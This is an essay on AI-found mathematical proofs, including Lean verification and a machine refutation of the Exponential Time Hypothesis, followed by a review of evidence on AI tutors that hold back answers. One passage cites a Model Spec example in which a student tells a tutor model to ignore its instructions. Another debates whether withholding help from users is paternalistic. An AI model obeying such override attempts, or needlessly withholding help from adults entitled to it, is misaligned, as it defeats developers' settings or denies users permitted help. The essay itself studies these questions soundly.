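
To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and results it has already accepted. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions as written, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. Suppose a file defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, which wrongly includes 1. In a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, 8 = 1 + 7 would then count as a valid sum. Lean could verify a correct proof of this weaker statement, and Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, add that the libraries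 a proof relies on can contain unnoticed problems, and that Lean doesn't check claims made only in the accompanying paper.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean code. A person who read a line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 23 years to finish it. A day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, observe that mathematicians could then justify accepting the theorem. Mathematicians still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

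Long before AI, mathematicians could check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't give any. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

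### How researchers came to understand one machine proof

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host must decide which of *n* people to invite, subject to conditions that each name three people, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Cleo". The puzzle is to determine whether any guest list meets all the conditions. Trying every list takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for thirty people. Cleverer methods had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ, which still grows exponentially.

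In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesised that no method could escape this kind of growth. According to ETH, there is a constant *c* greater than 0 such that, in the hardest cases, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps:

log₂(steps) ≥ *c* × *n*

If *c* were 0.1, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra people. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time, as given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), satisfies:

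log₂(steps) ≤ *C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Here *C* is another constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so the right-hand side eventually falls below *c* × *n* for any *c*, however small. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ people (65,536), 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.19 for 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

The algorithm is useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind can't beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Almost all the value of the refutation is therefore in what researchers can learn from it.

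Researchers first had to work out what the result changed. They had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. If ETH were true, for example, nobody could find *k* mutual friends in a large social network much faster than by trying every group of *k* people. That claim may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it. The algorithm doesn't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't settle P versus NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann Hypothesis is proved.

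People then began to simplify the proof. OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper, and Anthropic had released its own refutation. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that accepted a weaker bound to make the argument simpler. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas were their own.

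A person who understands a proof can also explain why the result takes the form it does. In Anthropic's version, each level of the algorithm squares the number of nodes (the points of a network) it handles and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring 2 repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256 and so on, so it takes *k* = log₂ log₂ *n* levels to reach *n* nodes. If each level multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, all the levels together multiply it by (1/√2)ᵏ = 1/√(log₂ *n*), which explains the square root in the bound. Lean can certify the bound without anyone noticing this pattern, but someone who notices it can look for a better step, such as one with a factor of 1/2 per level, which would give 1/log₂ *n*.

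Other researchers started repairing the theory that had depended on ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only much faster algorithms, those whose exponent is *n* to the power 0.99 or any other power below 1. The new algorithm is far slower than that, so it does not refute the older hypothesis, and researchers can use that hypothesis to recover weaker versions of many of the lost results.

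Specialists may not study other machine proofs as quickly. Hundreds of published results depended on ETH, so many people had a reason to look at its refutation right away. Another OpenAI proof extended a 2016 theorem by Henry Yuen, who writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumes the proof is correct but will need time to digest it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results it announced in October. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, are among those studying its refutation.

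### Does it matter who finds a proof?

The geometer William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that mathematicians make progress by improving human understanding, not only by accumulating theorems. He had learned this partly from his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He proved so many results about them that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He thought one reason was that his papers presented the theorems without the way of thinking that had led to them.

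True and useful results are worth having, whoever finds them. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and OpenAI's Codex to generate proofs for five problems about Banach spaces, a subject in mathematical analysis. They checked and edited the proofs themselves, without the proof assistant Lean. One of the problems arose from a 2008 paper by Kevin Beanland and a colleague, and Beanland later posted it on a public forum. Someone who has wondered about a question for years benefits from learning the answer, even if a model found it.

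A bare answer can also correct a mistaken belief. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, so mathematicians now know to stop trying to prove it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture.

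The reply is right about results that people can use without understanding them. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm has no reason to care who discovered it. But nobody can use the ETH algorithm, so Thurston's standard fits that case better. If no one had studied the refutation, researchers would have known only that they could no longer rely on a large part of their theory.

### The Leiden Declaration

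The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a conference in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers and historians. A smaller working group, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote the text over the next eight months. Individuals can sign it, and the group encourages professional organisations to endorse it.

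Three of its clauses deal with responsibility and credit:

| Subject | What the declaration asks |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Human authors alone answer for the correctness of the arguments and for complete, accurate citations |
| Authorship | Credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems |
| Attribution | Authors actively look for the work a result depends on, and say so in the paper if they can't trace it |

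Mathematicians have already departed from the clause on authorship. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author of Anthropic's ETH paper, and Alpöge shared credit for the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. The clause on responsibility is hard to apply to a proof of 17 million lines. Its authors can vouch for the theorem's statement and for having run the checker, but not for having read every step.

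The proof about fluids shows how difficult attribution can be. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Careful citation can't settle such a dispute, because it is about what the company knew and when.

Participants at the Leiden conference also disagreed. Its organisers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), report in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that some looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts might contain something essential to the craft. Participants also differed on whether formal proofs should have a larger or smaller role in research and teaching.

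The declaration describes AI as it was in May 2026, and parts of it are already dated. The first threat it lists is plausible but faulty proofs, which are less of a worry when a result comes with a Lean proof of the right statement. Its advice to governments, "Don't believe the hype", also looks less wise after the autumn's results. But its complaint that companies announce results before mathematicians can evaluate them has become more relevant now that OpenAI has released hundreds of manuscripts in one day.

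### Three descriptions of the new practice

Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written entirely without AI and the other entirely by AI. A reader can learn the same mathematics from both, but readers used to take a published proof as evidence that its author had understood something, much as teachers did with a good essay. Hadari and Koberda concede that this evidence was never conclusive. A person can produce a paper by mechanical calculation with little understanding, or come to understand an AI's proof deeply by studying it.

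They divide mathematical work into four kinds, all of which occur in the history of ETH. The new bound and its proof are knowledge. Seeing how the bound arises from repeated squaring is understanding. Rebuilding the theory on an older hypothesis is what they call making sense, which means fitting a result into the wider subject and changing the subject where necessary. The last kind is figuring out, which means finding the concepts and questions that make a confusing situation intelligible. Impagliazzo and Paturi did this in 1999, even though their hypothesis turned out to be false.

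López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, compares mathematics done by people, language models and proof checkers together to film-making, where no single author makes the whole product. He sets five conditions for such a studio to count as a legitimate human practice:

1. Others can trace how the result came about.
2. At least one responsible person can reconstruct the decisive reasoning.
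3. The responsible people can find a serious error and work out what else it affects.
4. They can stop the release or withdraw the result.
5. They publicly endorse only claims they are competent to judge.

López-Corona calls a studio "degenerate" if it fails these conditions but still presents its work as properly governed human mathematics. A correct proof that no person can reconstruct can therefore still come from a degenerate studio. A company can avoid the label by admitting that nobody has understood the proof yet. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it calls its manuscripts raw data.

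Tian and Narayanan work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They divide research into four stages: formulating a problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. They want researchers to report what AI did at each stage, because "the AI proved the theorem" can describe very different things. The table applies their stages to two of the ETH proofs.

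| Stage | OpenAI | Mazor and Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating | People, in 1999 | People, in 1999 |
| Solving | OpenAI's model | Mainly the authors, exploring ideas with ChatGPT |
| Verifying | Lean, for a slightly weaker bound | Presumably the authors, as in an ordinary paper |
| Explaining | Largely left to outside experts | An 18-page paper, written with some help from ChatGPT |

OpenAI's proof is stronger on verification, and Mazor and Pass's is stronger on explanation. Tian and Narayanan rate verification separately for reasoning and for numerical calculations. They treat a theorem as only as secure as its weakest essential step, so even a perfect calculation doesn't secure the theorem if nobody has checked the argument connecting them.

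Their scheme is the most practical of the three, since authors could fill it in for any paper in a few minutes. But an author can report that she checked and rewrote a proof without showing that she understands it. López-Corona proposes testing understanding with an "understanding audit", in which people reconstruct the proof's strategy, identify its assumptions, diagnose an error and adapt the argument to a nearby case. He says nobody has yet validated the audit as a measure of understanding.

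### How to train new mathematicians

Doctoral students often begin with a modest question that an earlier paper left open. Acuaviva and Acuaviva built an automated system that searches papers for such questions and tries to answer them. Plenty of unsolved problems will remain, but those the AI can't solve are likely to be too hard for beginners.

A student can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, just as undergraduates learn from textbook exercises. But she can't publish the answer as new, and universities use publications to decide whom to hire.

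Hadari and Koberda argue that societies should keep training mathematicians even if AI permanently outperforms people at research. They reason that doing mathematics is part of a good life for some people, and that each generation owes the next a chance to take part. They also warn that if a tradition of training experts disappears, AI might not restore it. These are good reasons to keep teaching advanced mathematics, but they don't establish how many professional mathematicians a country should employ. Hadari and Koberda don't insist on preserving today's departments and journals.

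Commelin and colleagues propose that universities revise their courses to put more weight on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising arguments, and that students help decide the changes. But criticism may be hard to teach on its own. Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest that people learn to find mistakes partly by doing the work themselves.

López-Corona's proposals address this better. He wants departments to preserve settings where students solve problems without AI. He also wants employers to value candidates who can reconstruct a proof aloud, diagnose errors or maintain formal libraries, instead of judging them mainly by their number of papers. A student could then show her ability on a theorem that AI had proved first.

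Machine proofs could be used to train students. Fortnow reports complaints that OpenAI's October papers were badly written, but recalls the computer scientist Noam Nisan telling him that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details. A supervisor could ask a student to rewrite one of these proofs so that a colleague could follow it. But the student might ask Claude to do it, since Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model.

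Departments could test whether early practice without AI helps by randomly assigning half of their new doctoral students to work without it for a year, while the rest used it freely. Both groups would then have to find an error planted in an unfamiliar machine proof and explain the proof's main idea, both without help.

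## Assistants and rules meant to keep people thinking

Students will have access to a chatbot whatever their department decides, so the chatbot's design affects how much of the work they do themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer versions of their assistants that hold back answers, and governments have started to write rules for such products. Most of the trials with good results took place in lessons, where pupils couldn't easily use an ordinary chatbot instead.

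### The same problem with two assistants

In an invented example, a pupil pastes a homework problem, (3/4 ÷ 2/3) − 1/2, into an ordinary assistant. The assistant answers 5/8 and shows three lines of working, and the pupil copies the answer and moves on.

A tutoring assistant responds to the same message by asking how she could turn the division into multiplication. She writes 3/4 × 3/2 = 9/8. The assistant confirms this and asks what she needs to do before she can subtract 1/2. She writes 9/8 − 4/8 = 5/8.

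| Part of the work | With the ordinary assistant | With the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | Assistant | Pupil, prompted by questions |
| Dividing | Assistant | Pupil |
| Subtracting | Assistant | Pupil |
| Checking | Nobody | Assistant |

Both assistants could run on the same model. ChatGPT's study mode, for example, is a set of instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and gives to the model along with the student's messages, according to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026).

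### Hints before answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) quotes the company's aim of helping students "learn something — not just finish something". *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains an idea gradually and checks the user's understanding with short questions. Claude has a similar learning mode.

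The best evidence for hints is still Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that plain GPT-4 caused. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older tutoring software in which learners who kept clicking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less.

A hint helps only if the learner can carry out the step it names. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, one participant asked how to work out (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, and the assistant explained how to begin. The participant then guessed 1/3 and 2/4, learned that both were wrong, and asked for the answer. A worked example with different numbers might have been more useful then than another hint. Maier and colleagues also cite a finding that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

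### Requiring an attempt first

Fourie and Mannaa both advise people to do some of the work before they turn to AI, and an assistant could enforce this by staying locked until the user has attempted the task. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a similar restriction. They had 334 university students prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read on their own before they could use the tutor. The wait was ten minutes, and the tutor ran on GPT-4, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*.

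Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who could use it from the start did significantly better than those who had to wait. This counts against making students wait, but not necessarily against making them attempt a problem first. Attempting a problem shows a student what she can't do, whereas a student who reads for ten minutes may get stuck on the second page with nobody to ask. A direct test would lock the assistant until students had submitted an attempt, however poor, and compare their later unassisted scores with those of students who could use it immediately.

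### Questions back to the user

*A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) suggests using AI as a Socratic dialogue partner that asks students questions and challenges their assumptions. Google trained a model for teaching, LearnLM, and tested it in five British secondary schools with the mathematics platform Eedi in May and June 2025.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform provided a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. LearnLM was instructed to help pupils find their own mistakes by asking questions. Human tutors read every message it drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

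| Support after a mistake | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils answered the next topic's first question without help, so the last column is the better measure of learning. LearnLM's advantage over the hints is fairly secure, but its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors isn't, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The next topic came soon afterwards, so the trial can't show how much pupils remembered a month later.

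The tutors found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but they changed about a quarter of the drafts. The most common reason, given for 44% of the changes, was that LearnLM's pace was frustrating pupils. One tutor described a child who had already got the answer and only wanted to leave, but LearnLM asked the child to dig deeper into why. About one draft in nine therefore needed a person to adjust the pace (0.256 × 0.443 = 11%), and the results might have been worse without that help.

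### Feedback on one's own reliance

An assistant can also leave every answer available and show people how they have been using it. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults. After a short review of the rules for fractions, participants practised on ten problems, then solved six new ones without AI. They knew from the start that they would do the last six alone.

One group practised without AI. Four other groups had an assistant running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It gave guidance by default but provided the full answer to anyone who asked. After each problem, two of these groups also received a short feedback note written by the same model. The note described how the person had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, then gave them something to think about. Someone who had asked for a full solution might be told that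 they had practised reading a method rather than producing one. The notes never told people to use the assistant less, because Maier and colleagues wanted to see what people would choose rather than whether they would follow instructions.

Two groups earned points that depended on how they used the assistant, and one of these groups also got feedback. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

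Maier and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected that access to AI would lower test scores, and that both the feedback and the points would reduce requests for full answers and raise test scores.

| Condition | People | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
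| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The difference between the AI-only group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues think their assistant did little harm because it gave answers only when asked, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment, most people with AI used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they had no group whose assistant gave answers unprompted, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

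Feedback halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). With the groups combined, people with feedback solved about 65.5% of the test problems and people who had AI without feedback solved about 60%, a difference of roughly 0.17 SD. People with feedback were just as likely as those without it to ask for at least one full answer, but after doing so, they asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

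The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Both results just miss the conventional threshold for significance under the more usual two-sided test, where chance would produce differences this large about 5% and 6% of the time. And people who got feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

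It is also unclear how the feedback worked. People's odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of problems on which they asked for full answers. Even if the requests caused the whole difference, the 5-point drop in requests would raise the odds by only about 21% (1/√0.68 = 1.21), less than half of the estimated gain. The rest may be luck, or the feedback may have made people work harder in ways the chat records don't show. The feedback did not make people better at predicting their own scores.

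The points didn't clearly affect either outcome. They made people consult the assistant on about a quarter fewer problems, but 63% of the remaining requests were for full answers, compared with 51% among people who had only feedback. A penalty for asking seems to discourage people from seeking help of any kind, though larger rewards or real money might have worked differently.

### Teaching students how to ask

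Teachers can try to change how students use a chatbot without changing the chatbot. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance on using AI in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. From the second week, some students practised without AI, some used GPT-4o mini freely, and some used the same model after training in how to ask it for help. The training taught students to ask for reasoning before answers, take hints one step at a time, and check what the model wrote. Everyone took the quizzes and a final exam without help, and the exam came two weeks after the last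 quiz.

| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice assignment, AI allowed in two groups | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Last quiz, no help | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam, no help | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

Free users did best on the last practice assignment, and guided users did best on the quiz that followed, but these averages come from only 37 students, 12 or 13 in each group. On the final exam, guided users were 14.2 points ahead of free users (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 28.7) and 14.4 points ahead of students without AI (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 31.1). These intervals are wide enough that either difference could be zero or very large.

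Amanlou and colleagues also did not assign students at random. After reading the chats, they moved two students who had ignored the guidance into the free-use group, and two free users who had behaved as if they had been trained into the guided group. They did this before looking at the results, but careful students probably learn more with or without a chatbot. In groups of twelve, such a swap would widen the gap between the groups' average scores by 10 points if the students moved into the guided group scored 30 points higher than those moved out.

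Guidance changed behaviour somewhat. When students were compared by their original groups, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules in their chats, compared with 2.4 for free users. It is doubtful that this is enough to improve learning, because Franco and colleagues found that written guidance did not raise exam scores. Contractor and Reyes describe that trial, at the University of Nottingham, as a randomised experiment in which 572 students spent about 35 minutes learning Esperanto. The Tehran students had training, weekly reminders and several weeks to form habits, so the two results could both be right. The Nottingham trial is still the better evidence because it was larger and randomised.

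### Tutors in lessons and courses

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compares a purpose-built tutor based on GPT-4 with a class in which students solved problems together. In a Harvard physics course in 2023, 194 students took one lesson in each format. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. However, the tests came right after the lessons. The researchers had also written the tutor's materials and step-by-step solutions for these topics, so a general chatbot might not do as well.

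The World Bank's Nigerian programme relied more on teachers. In 2024, secondary pupils in Benin City used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, under teachers' guidance in after-school sessions twice a week for six weeks. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from additional teaching time rather than AI.

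Google's trial in Sierra Leone avoids that problem because AI lessons replaced ordinary ones. Researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils, to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Teachers set the goals and opening questions, pupils worked in pairs sharing a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in the other classes received the same training. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro and, towards the end, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

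Classes with Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher on a test that an outside organisation designed and ran (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Stronger pupils gained more, with an estimated benefit of 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Google's researchers acknowledge that new classroom technology often widens such gaps, and suspect that motivation and reading skills held weaker pupils back. About a fifth of the pupils missed at least one of the two tests, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans for trials, but this was unrelated to which classes had AI.

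OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. The control group used Google and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but in neuroscience any difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI attributes some of this to technical problems that cut into study time, and is developing a broader set of measures of how students learn over months. A commentator on Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* page is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That is a fair reason to want outsiders to run the studies, but exam scores do miss things such as persistence. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable trial of Claude's learning mode.

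An AI tutor can also lower students' grades and participation. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add a GPT-4o tutor to their course websites. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports results for the 2,379 students. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. About 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

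The trial doesn't establish that the students learned less. Course grades depend on each instructor's marking, and with 15 instructors on each side, a few strict ones could shift the average. Instructors who had the tutor may also have set fewer online activities, which would lower participation even if students' effort didn't change. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the trial important but questions its headline result. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a chatbot helps students because its makers call it a tutor. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a study of an introductory marketing course, found no significant effect of a similar tutor on grades, interest or confidence.

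| Trial | Tutor | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | GPT-4 with prepared solutions | Active class | About twice the learning |
| Nigeria | Copilot with teachers | No extra lessons | +0.31 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini Guided Learning with teachers | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT study mode | Web search without AI | Gain in one of two subjects |
| Maryland | GPT-4o on the course website | Same courses without it | Grades −0.37 SD |

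None of these trials compared the tutor with an ordinary chatbot running on the same model, so they show whether the whole package beats its alternative, but not whether holding back answers is the reason. Bastani's and Bassner's teams made that comparison and got conflicting results. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, the teachers may have mattered as much as the software.

### Switching to an assistant that just answers

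Pupils who get tired of an assistant's questions can look for answers elsewhere. Maier and colleagues cite work by Kapoor and colleagues on teaching assistants with optional limits, which users could get around when unrestricted help was available. ChatGPT's study mode is also optional, and Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team accepts that the standard version can serve as an "answer machine".

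Nobody seems to have measured how often students switch from their school's tutor to ordinary ChatGPT. A student who switches disappears from the tutor's records, and the company that runs ChatGPT doesn't know what she was using before. The available figures show only how often people try to get answers in particular settings. In Sierra Leone, where pupils shared a device in a lesson, 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, where participants could get a full answer with one request, 39% of the AI-only group asked for at least one. Doing homework alone at night is more like the experiment, with the added temptation of finishing sooner.

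Many pupils use the tutoring tool too little to get tired of it. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes what education researchers call the "five-percent problem": only about one student in twenty uses learning software as much as its makers recommend. Arizona schools offered Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, to 6,000 pupils, and half of them solved at least two problems a week with it. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which is a more common recommendation. The pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been keener on mathematics.

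Pupils seem to stay with a tutoring assistant when it is part of a lesson. Teachers chose the problems for Goblins, and teachers ran the lessons in Sierra Leone, where 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours. Schools have little control over which assistant pupils use for homework, so a supervised test gives pupils a better reason not to switch assistants than any software setting does.

### What developers tell their models

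If people can always switch to an ordinary assistant, it matters how that assistant behaves. Liu and colleagues argue that a good mentor sometimes declines to help, and that developers should design AI to build people's long-term abilities as well as finish tasks. Models currently tend to do the opposite. While preparing their experiment, Maier and colleagues noticed that their model often gave full answers nobody had requested.

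OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. Published versions have included an example in which a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that guides students instead of giving answers. When a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model continues to tutor in the recommended reply. So a school that builds a tutor on an OpenAI model can expect the limits it sets to hold. The document's discussion of dependence is mostly about emotional reliance, such as that of a lonely person who withdraws from friends. The Model Spec doesn't require ordinary ChatGPT to make users do their own homework.

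Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it, Claude should just provide it. This changes if the person has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for her. Under the constitution, Claude should also support people's independent thinking.

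This is a sensible standard, but it is often unclear from a request which case applies. A request for (3/4 ÷ 2/3) − 1/2 with no context could come from a pupil or a carpenter. Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant explain the idea, then ask whether the user wants to apply it or see the solution. This adds one message for the carpenter and makes the pupil choose deliberately.

Neither document shows how models behave in practice. HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, sends assistants simulated requests and has another model grade the replies. One of its six parts measures whether an assistant encourages learning when the user has shown that they want to learn. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for people's agency overall, with large differences between companies. Those models are now old, and a good grade for one reply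 doesn't show that a real user would learn more. Records from real lessons are more informative. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions, though Gemini was running in a mode built for teaching.

### Public rules

England's rules are the most specific about keeping pupils thinking. In January 2026, the Department for Education added a section on cognitive development to its safety standards for AI products in schools. By default, products should give help in stages and ask pupils for their own input before giving full answers. This matches the hint-giving design that worked in Turkey. But the standards only cover products that schools and colleges use, not the ordinary chatbot on a pupil's phone.

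The Chinese education ministry's guidelines of May 2025 bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own and let older pupils do more under guidance. Pupils may not hand in AI-generated text as their own homework. Kelly and Burkell similarly recommend delaying AI for complex tasks until the later years of school. They note that pupils usually learn arithmetic before they get a calculator, whereas new drivers who always use satellite navigation may never learn to find their way. They accept that the evidence on navigation suggests cause and effect in both directions, since people with a poor sense of direction also use navigation systems more.

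In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published non-binding guidance that proposes a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. As Amanlou and colleagues summarise it, the guidance favours critical engagement and verification over passively accepting what a model writes. This recommendation describes a good habit but gives schools little help in developing it in students.

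In education, the European Union's AI Act deals mainly with decisions about students. It classes systems as high-risk if they decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned, or watch for cheating in tests, and it bans most systems that infer students' emotions. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them. An AI tutor that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their lessons could count as high-risk, and its makers would then have to manage risks and provide for human oversight. The Act has no rule against chatbots doing pupils' homework.

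All these rules came before most of the evidence. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could support causal conclusions, up from 20 in its review eight months earlier. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. Governments would do well to require companies to report how well people perform without assistance after using their products, and to revise the details as more trials finish.

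### Is it paternalistic to withhold help?

An adult who asks a question is entitled to decide whether to learn the method or just get the answer. A nurse converting a dose at three in the morning shouldn't have to answer a question about ratios first. An assistant that withholds the answer puts its own view of the user's interests above the user's view, which philosophers call paternalism. Withholding answers can also be unfair, because a confident student can ignore the assistant or pay for another one, while a weaker student may give up.

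Defenders of such limits reply that what people want in the moment often conflicts with what they want for themselves. A student may resolve in September to do her own problem sets, then ask for the answers at midnight in November. If she chose study mode and would still approve of it the next morning, holding back the answer respects her own decision. The constitution's test of what a person would endorse on reflection rests on the same reasoning.

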